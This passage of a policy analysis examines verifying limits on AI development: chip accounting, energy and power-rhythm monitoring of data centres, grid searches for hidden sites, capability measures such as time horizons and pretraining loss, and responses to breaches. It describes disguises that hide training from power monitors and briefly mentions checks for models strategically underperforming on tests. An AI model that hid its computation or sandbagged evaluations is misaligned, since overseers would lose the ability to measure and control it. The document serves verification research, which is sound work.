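| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 million | 17% |

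They expect that further research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch's survey, which covered only large data centres, had located just 15 per cent of the chips.

An error of 2 per cent in this balance would be good by the standards of plutonium accounting, but 2 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 400,000, enough for four clusters of 100,000. If each of these chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in about a week. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed ceilings, would take about ten weeks.

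The real error is larger than 2 per cent. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership figures. It had not subtracted one company's chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 5 per cent, or a million H100-equivalents. (A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents, and the 20.2 million is probably in the same unit.) The database behind the totals, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, also omits some smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips. An inspector would have to measure both the omitted and the retired chips, much as a plutonium plant has to measure its waste.

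The chance of finding the missing chips depends on how many are in one place.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What makes the site stand out | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little: hospitals and hotels have similar cooling units | Somewhere between the other two rows |
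| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing visible: the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody were hiding them, but could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a state that was hiding its sites.

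### A baseline that keeps moving

An inspector who cannot find the chips might instead look for suspicious growth in a country's or company's chip purchases, which requires a baseline. The expected loss at an honest plutonium plant is zero, whereas honest AI companies buy more chips every year, and the rate of growth changes.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the growth of total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In steady growth, sales and total capacity rise at the same rate, so an inspector could reasonably have used either figure as the baseline. After two years, annual sales would be 6.3 times the starting level at 2.5-fold growth and 10.9 times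 at 3.3-fold growth.

Even a correct growth rate leaves a large uncertainty. Suppose companies bought 8 million chips last year and sales grow 2.5-fold, to 20 million. If the inspector knows this year's figure to within 20 per cent, it could be off by 4 million chips, half of last year's total. A violator could divert a million chips and stay well within that margin. Even 20 per cent is optimistic for most chips. Epoch's 90 per cent ranges extend about 15 to 20 per cent either side of the central estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, but to about 1.5 times higher or lower for most chips.

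In an industry of constant size, a running total would gradually reduce this uncertainty. If each year's figure had an independent error of 20 per cent, the error in a ten-year total would be only 6 per cent. Growth prevents most of that improvement, because the latest year makes up most of the total and its error has had no time to average out. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year and each year's figure has an independent relative error *ε*, the relative error of the total never falls below

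*ε* × √((*g* − 1) / (*g* + 1))

With *g* = 2.5 and *ε* = 20 per cent, the lower limit is 13 per cent, however long the record is. Quarterly figures could lower it to about 7 per cent if their errors were independent, but Epoch derives some of them by spreading yearly or half-yearly totals evenly over the quarters. More data does not reduce an error that affects every year in the same direction, like the error from a faulty scale at a plutonium plant.

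Legitimate growth is also uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and a shift to more powerful models accounted for the rest. At the industry average of 2.5-fold a year, shipments would have grown by 26 per cent, so a CUSUM test set to that average would have put the quarter 59 per cent above the baseline. The leading laboratories grow faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An inspector could widen the allowance until none of these cases caused an alarm, but a violator could then grow just as fast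 without causing one.

*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines why arms control works for some technologies and fails for others, even though nearly all have both civilian and military uses. It attributes the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish the military use from the civilian one. If the two look alike, an inspector needs closer access to detect a violation. The second is how widely the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When a state uses it more widely, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when the two uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widely integrated.

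AI chips fit that description. A company that doubles its stock to serve more customers orders the same chips, rents the same kind of building and signs the same electricity contract as one preparing a prohibited training run. More precise sales figures would improve the count but wouldn't show which company is preparing the run, because the two differ only in intent until it begins. Once it begins, their chips also run different computations, which an inspector may be able to observe.

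### How much a site has computed

Every calculation uses energy, so a site's electricity consumption should limit how much it could have computed. An inspector could put a meter on the supply cable, where it does not depend on the operator's chips or software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is.

The operator declares a number of operations, *C*, and the inspector checks whether the metered energy is consistent with it. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the cost ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. Within a single format it still varied by a factor of two, depending on the numbers themselves. If the declared work was cheaper than the inspector has to allow for, the difference could have powered something else:

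hidden operations ≤ ((*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *C* + *E*) / *r*ₕ

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the least and most energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, *E* is the uncertainty in the energy used for idling and other overheads, and *r*ₕ is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

If every uncertainty favoured the violator at once, the meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the site could have computed at full speed in its declared format. The researchers constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. When they let the inspector re-run the declared work under the same conditions and added other restrictions, the upper bound fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

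These results already assume a perfect meter, so a better instrument would not improve them. A longer record would not help either, because the possible hidden work grows in proportion to the declared work. Even under the tightest bound, a large site could hide a lot of computation. Ten thousand H100s at full speed perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If the A100 result also holds for H100s, the site could hide up to 5.9 per cent of that, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 18 times the lowest proposed treaty ceiling.

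### The rhythm of training

The same team had more success with the pattern of power use than the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a site that claims only to run finished models for users, which engineers call inference. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Chips running inference have no such shared cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times.

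Companies keep measurements of whole facilities private, so the researchers simulated them. They simulated training with a published model based on measurements of chips and data centres. They simulated inference with a model they built themselves and have not checked against real recordings. Each simulated site ran one large job, which took 90 per cent of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. The large job was inference at honest sites and training at violators' sites. The main comparison used 200 five-minute recordings from each kind of site.

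The test has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical level in that frame.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that collects the most strength, after deducting a penalty each time it changes frequency.
4. Raise an alarm if the average score along that path is above a threshold.

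The path can bend because real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm probability, the test detected between 96 and 100 per cent of training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 23 per cent of runs with moderate drift. The better test needs only a modest meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. The false-alarm figure is uncertain because it rests on two alarms in 200 simulated recordings.

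The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of them, the test still caught at least 95 per cent of the recordings. The two most effective disguises hid 55 and 73 per cent of recordings, but in experiments with a small language model they raised the training compute needed to reach the same result by 267 and 93 per cent respectively. Nobody has measured this increase for a large model.

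### An alarm that can run indefinitely

False alarms accumulate when a test is repeated, and a day contains 288 five-minute windows. If each window's test has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest site would have about a 94 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead used an e-value test, which allows the inspector to check after every window and stop at any time.

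The method resembles a series of fair bets against the site's honesty. The inspector starts with 1 unit. After each window, it works out a p-value, *p*, which is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high. It then multiplies its holdings by the e-value

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

| Share of honest windows that score as high, *p* | Holdings multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
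| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0002 | 35 |

At an honest site, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair. The inspector raises an alarm if its holdings ever reach 1,000. At an honest site, the chance of this is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the inspector watches, because fair bets keep the average holding at 1. If more than 1 in 1,000 inspectors at honest sites reached 1,000 and then stopped betting, their holdings alone would bring the average across all the inspectors above 1. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

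Two windows with the strongest possible evidence are enough to raise an alarm, since 35 × 35 is more than 1,000, but weaker evidence takes longer. The researchers simulated 2,000 honest sites for a day each and got three false alarms, consistent with the 0.1 per cent limit. They then simulated 200 day-long training runs under each of the two best disguises.

| Time watched | Runs detected, disguise that hides 55% of windows | Runs detected, disguise that hides 73% |
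|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The other 13 per cent of the runs in the last column went undetected all day, and for nearly all of them more time would not have helped. The inspector's holdings grow in the long run only if the geometric mean of the p-values is below 0.25. At an honest site it is about 0.37, and the holdings typically shrink by about 18 per cent a window, because most multipliers are below 1 even though their average is 1. A run whose p-values have a geometric mean of 0.3 differs from honest activity, but the inspector's holdings still shrink in the long run.

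Smaller bets would catch some of these runs. With the multiplier 0.9/*p*^0.1, which is also fair, holdings grow whenever the geometric mean of *p* is below about 0.35. But even the strongest evidence would then take ten windows to cause an alarm instead of two. No way of betting can help when the scores look like those from an honest site. Fifteen of the 200 runs under the stronger disguise set off the single-window test in 2 per cent of windows or fewer, close to the 1 per cent at an honest site.

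The inspector is also slow to detect a violation that starts late, a case these simulations did not cover because training was under way from the first window. After one honest day the inspector's holdings have typically shrunk to about 10⁻²⁴. If a violation starts then, the alarm takes at least 18 windows, or an hour and a half, to sound, even if every window gives the strongest evidence. The inspector can start again with 1 unit each day, much as a CUSUM returns to zero, but each new start adds a chance of a false alarm of up to 0.1 per cent. With a thousand sites, there could be one false alarm a day.

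The guarantee also covers only chance errors at sites that resemble the simulated honest ones. The researchers tried five loads that look like training but are not, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle, a power controller and user requests sent at regular intervals. Three classifiers that separated ordinary inference from training perfectly labelled each of the five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. An honest site with such a load would set off the e-value test almost as surely as a violator, and watching for longer would make the false alarm more certain. A site allowed to do some small training runs would cause the same problem. To resolve these alarms, someone has to find out what produces the rhythm, for example by switching off the suspected equipment.

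### Small sites on the power grid

A meter on the supply cable helps only if the inspector knows the site exists. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asks whether American electricity records could reveal undeclared sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Including cooling, it would draw about 26 kW continuously, as much as about 20 American households.

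A training site with its own electricity meter would be fairly conspicuous. According to a federal survey, only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. Most businesses also close at night, so their average load is about half their peak, while a training site runs at nearly full power constantly. Parshall looked for buildings above 50 kW whose average load exceeded 90 per cent of the peak in a typical month. Only 6 qualified in a sample of 796 buildings with real meter readings, and only about 8 in 492,000 did in a national computer model.

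At the false-alarm rate in the measured sample, about 3,700 of the 492,000 buildings would need a visit, compared with 8 in the model. Neither figure covers buildings between 25 and 50 kW, where the smallest training site would fall.

A site inside a larger business, behind that business's meter, is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that the extra load would go unnoticed if the host normally used at least five times as much. About 235,000 places in the United States could hide 16 chips on that basis, and fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048. The inspector would have to visit them at random. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of *m* hidden sites, it has to visit a fraction

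*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)

of the possible hosts. For 131 hidden sites the fraction is 2.3 per cent, and for 13 it is 21 per cent. The table shows the visits needed each year to find one site within two years. Parshall chose that period because a longer run would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods. The last column is the worst case for the inspector, in which small sites can also hide in much larger hosts.

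| Size of hidden run | Sites with 16 chips | Visits a year | Sites with 128 chips | Visits a year | Visits a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 804 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. Splitting a run across more sites of the same size does not protect the violator, because finding any one site exposes the project. Small runs are hard to detect, and better algorithms keep making them more useful.

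The visit counts assume that every visit to the right building succeeds and that the first screening misses nothing. If half of those visits failed and a simple screening test missed as many sites as Parshall estimates, the number of visits would rise about fourfold, to more than 10,000 a year for the 131 sites. Nearly all of these visits would be to innocent businesses.

Utilities can also compare meters at different levels of the grid. The power flowing into a line should equal the sum of the customers' readings plus losses, and a difference suggests an unmetered load. On the California Institute of Technology campus, the unexplained remainder normally fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kW, so a new load of 26 kW stood out clearly. But ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kW about once a day, and a site that grew in smaller steps would not stand out. The method starts by fitting a constant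 for steady losses, which absorbs any hidden load already running, so the inspector would notice that load only when it stopped or restarted. The tests on adjusted plutonium data had the same weakness.

By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from the public utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, about as much as a 16-chip site. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing readings from customers' meters with those from about 9,000 other devices. This is good evidence that patient accounting can find loads of this size when the power is stolen, but a violator who pays for the electricity leaves no unbilled power to detect.

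The study also assumes that the inspector can trust the grid's records and that hidden sites do not generate their own power. It therefore describes a government searching its own territory for private violators. A rival government hiding the chips itself would control those records.

### Evidence beyond a longer record

Longer observation helps detect violations when honest behaviour is stable enough to compare against and the errors in each measurement are independent. A declared inference site that secretly trains a model usually meets both conditions, and monitoring detects the training within hours. More time does little to expose chips that disappeared before counting began, a hidden load that was already running, or a violator who takes a fixed share of a growing market. Inspectors need a different kind of record for those cases.

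Indictments and investigative reporting have revealed chip smuggling that a world balance could not have detected even with perfect data, because smuggling moves chips from one owner to another without changing the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The central estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. The cases known from indictments and reporting add up to nearly 300,000. An earlier estimate for 2024 alone, by the American think tank CNAS (2025), ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

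A second set of accounts can also expose a diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries may classify the same goods differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but investigators can use it to decide where to look. Epoch AI also compares the supply of the specialised memory that AI chips need with its identified uses. In the last quarter of 2024, the share with no identified use rose to about 38 per cent of supply. This was large enough to notice, but explaining it took outside reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory at the time, ahead of new export controls.

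For chips not yet made, the best remedy is to count them instead of estimating. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. This is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the memory. The expected discrepancy would then be zero, as it is for sealed fuel assemblies, and fast growth would no longer matter. An inspector who knows where the chips are can also re-run some of the declared work. In the study of energy use, re-running work produced the tightest limit on hidden compute.

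Tracking cannot recover chips that are already missing. If a million are unaccounted for today and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, they will make up less than 1 per cent of it in two years, but they could still complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Finding them depends mainly on employees who report what they have seen, suppliers who keep sales records, and inspectors who can visit a building at short notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance, treats covert projects as a separate problem from monitoring declared chips. The first inventory under a treaty deserves the most effort because every later balance starts from it.

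## Limits on AI capability and gradual improvement

A treaty or a company could limit an AI model's capabilities rather than the chips or compute behind it. Compute has become a poor guide to capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed this in December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. But a capability limit requires a way to measure capability, and AI models now improve through frequent releases that each add a little.

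### Measuring ability in human time

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR pays specialists to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task is

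*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that doubling rate, a company that releases a model every month improves its time horizon by about 21 per cent with each release (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21).

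A gain of 21 per cent is hard to see in test results because it would raise the success rate on two-hour tasks only from 50 to 55 per cent. The test set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Even if all of them took two hours and each gave one independent pass or fail, the difference between two models' success rates would have a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, about as large as the five-point gain.

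The tests have far fewer tasks near the limit of what models can do. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range of one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. With 14 tasks, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard deviation of 19 points. Repeated runs help less than one might expect, because a model often gets the same result on a task every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and failed another third on every run. Running both models on the same tasks helps more, because an unusually easy or hard set then affects both.

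The error grows as models come close to passing every task, because there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which their success rate would fall to half. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor's estimate was about 5.3 hours, so even if that figure were exact, the improvement could have been anything from zero to twelvefold. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

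The human times are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A rule based on growth therefore has firmer support than one that bans models with horizons above, say, 40 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

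Equal growth in the time horizon does not always mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that requires new tests every time the horizon doubles would therefore be stricter in some ranges than in others.

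Public measurements also lag behind the models that companies have. METR cautions that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In early 2026 it studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A rule that applies only when a model is released would still miss one that a company uses for months in its own research.

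### Choosing the model to compare with

Suppose a company releases a model every month, and the time horizon of its models doubles every 3.6 months. One rule could require full safety tests when a model's horizon is at least double its predecessor's. Another could make the same comparison with the last model that had full tests.

| Months after full tests | Horizon relative to predecessor | Horizon relative to last fully tested model |
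|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 2.16, so full tests are due |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The first rule never requires full tests, even though the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The second requires them every 3.6 months on a smooth trend, or at every fourth release on this monthly schedule. A company that releases often enough will avoid full tests under the first rule, even if it isn't trying to.

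Measurement error would sometimes trigger tests by accident under the first rule. METR's 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If two successive models had independent errors of that size, an ordinary monthly gain would look like a doubling about 17 per cent of the time, or about twice a year. Testing both models on the same tasks would make this rarer. Error also affects the second rule, but it does not build up with the number of releases because only the first and last measurements matter, just as the intermediate stocks cancel out of a plutonium plant's running total.

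The rule must also specify which version of the test to use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for the same models on its old and revised sets of tasks. On the old set, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a gain of 47 per cent. On the revised set, the figures were 121 and 214 minutes, a gain of 77 per cent. Neither gain is a doubling, but an inspector who compared o3's old figure with GPT-5's new one would find a 2.3-fold increase.

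The remedy is to run the earlier model again on the new tasks, which is possible only if someone has kept it available. When METR revised its test, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

A false alarm here does little harm compared with one at a missile factory. It leads to another evaluation, which takes at least one to two weeks if METR runs it, and nobody has to accuse the developer of anything. That is a good reason to set a low threshold for new tests, and to add a date by which they are due even if the measured gain is small.

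### Triggers in company frameworks

The leading companies have written such rules for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as guidelines that include how and when a developer will assess dangerous capabilities and how the results affect decisions about development and release.

Early versions of AI developers' safety frameworks relied on "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to decide when to test models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, that December, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold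 increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Anthropic's October 2024 framework revision explicitly counted accumulated change by comparing each model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. It required another comprehensive assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these triggers may differ from the rules now in force.

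A calendar-based trigger becomes looser when progress speeds up. When METR first published its measurements in March 2025, time horizons had been doubling every seven months, so a six-month interval allowed a 1.8-fold increase. At the pace of November 2026, the same interval allows a 3.2-fold increase. To keep the same protection, a company would have to shorten the interval to about three months.

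According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic also began to track capability on a continuous index in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the values that best fit all the results. Models can then be compared even if they were not run on the same tests. Anthropic adapted the method from Epoch AI but relies mostly on its own private tests, so outsiders cannot reproduce its scores. The index makes accumulated change visible, but the company still has to decide how much change requires a full assessment.

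### A shared ceiling based on prediction

A ceiling on capability can be applied without choosing an earlier model for comparison. A model that passes the ceiling violates the limit whether it got there through a hundred small improvements or one large one.

In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure for such ceilings. It describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before later stages such as reinforcement learning. For *N* tokens, the loss is

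loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a lower figure is better for both. OpenAI's test uses its own private code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent between 0.99 and 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

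On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). These could loosen as confidence in safety and security grew and as people became more capable. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they had reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

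If companies can loosen a limit, they can do it in small steps that add up. If they moved the limit from 0.76 to 0.74, then to 0.72 and 0.70, each change would look minor compared with the previous limit. Pachocki's milestones are meant to prevent this, but they can work only if someone other than the company decides whether it has reached them. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

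There may be little time to agree on each step. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

### Kaplan's objections

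On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to basing a limit on it.

The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

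| Model | Loss after pre-training | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A company could therefore keep making a model more capable in small steps with almost no change in its loss.

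Kaplan also objected that a company can change a model's loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. The third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies because each measures it on its own code. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, so a common limit of 0.70 would represent different levels of capability at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies could solve this by measuring loss on a shared set of text, but they would have to keep it secret from the people who train the models.

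Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. The table supports this approach for any limit meant to hold against gradual improvement. Loss is still worth including because it can warn of a stronger model before later training begins, and measuring it does not depend on a supply of hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly thinks companies should publish perplexity even though it misses at least half the picture.

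### What a change in trend can show

A curve of measured capability cannot by itself show whether a change in its rate of increase came from a technical advance, a change in the test or a deliberate choice by the developer.

The 2024 speed-up in AI progress probably had a technical cause. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began to grow 90 per cent faster that April, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster in October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. The loss of OpenAI's models also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so better pre-training cannot explain most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

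Revising a test can produce a similar change without a new model. When METR replaced its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of how quickly AI time horizons had doubled since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March it also corrected a mistake in its calculations.

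The shape of OpenAI's loss curve could have a similar flaw. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5 per cent fewer tokens from the same code, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 with no change in the quality of prediction. That increase would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test data is small. The company could settle much of the question by recalculating the loss per character for every model.

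Even evaluators with inside access may not be able to establish why AI capabilities are advancing faster. METR examined non-public evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

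Deliberate choices can be harder to recognise because some are harmless. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. An outsider who saw only public releases could mistake such a pause, or a decision to keep a stronger model for internal use, for a technical slowdown. Releases that repeatedly fell just below a testing threshold would be more suspicious, especially if the company's internal models were well above it.

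A model can also score below its ability because its developer trained it to or because it is holding back. Before GPT-5's release, METR checked for this by using AI to review the model's written reasoning and asking OpenAI to complete a checklist about the test conditions (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). METR judged strategic underperformance unlikely, but expected such checks to need considerable work as models improved.

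## Responding to many small breaches

Even if a perfect test of an AI model showed that its developer had passed a limit, governments would still have to decide how to respond. In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé found a similar gap in plans for a nuclear test ban, because experts were concentrating on how to detect a secret test. In his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", he argued that detection would not deter a state that expected to discourage, avoid or withstand the reaction.

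### What follows detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) listed four possible consequences for a violator: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because memories are short. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé also thought that an injured government might drop sanctions to protect policies it cared about more.

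Restoring the balance is not much of a deterrent either. Iklé described the cheater's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose that a violation is worth *G* to the violator if nothing happens. With probability *p*, the other parties detect it and respond, which removes the gain and inflicts a further loss *P*. Cheating pays on average unless

*P* > *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

A response that only reverses the breach imposes no penalty, so a state can expect to gain from cheating whenever it has any chance of escaping a response. If a breach has a 50 per cent chance of drawing a response, the penalty has to exceed the gain to deter cheating. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of breaches but governments respond to only a tenth of those, the chance of a response is 9 per cent and the penalty has to be about ten times the gain.

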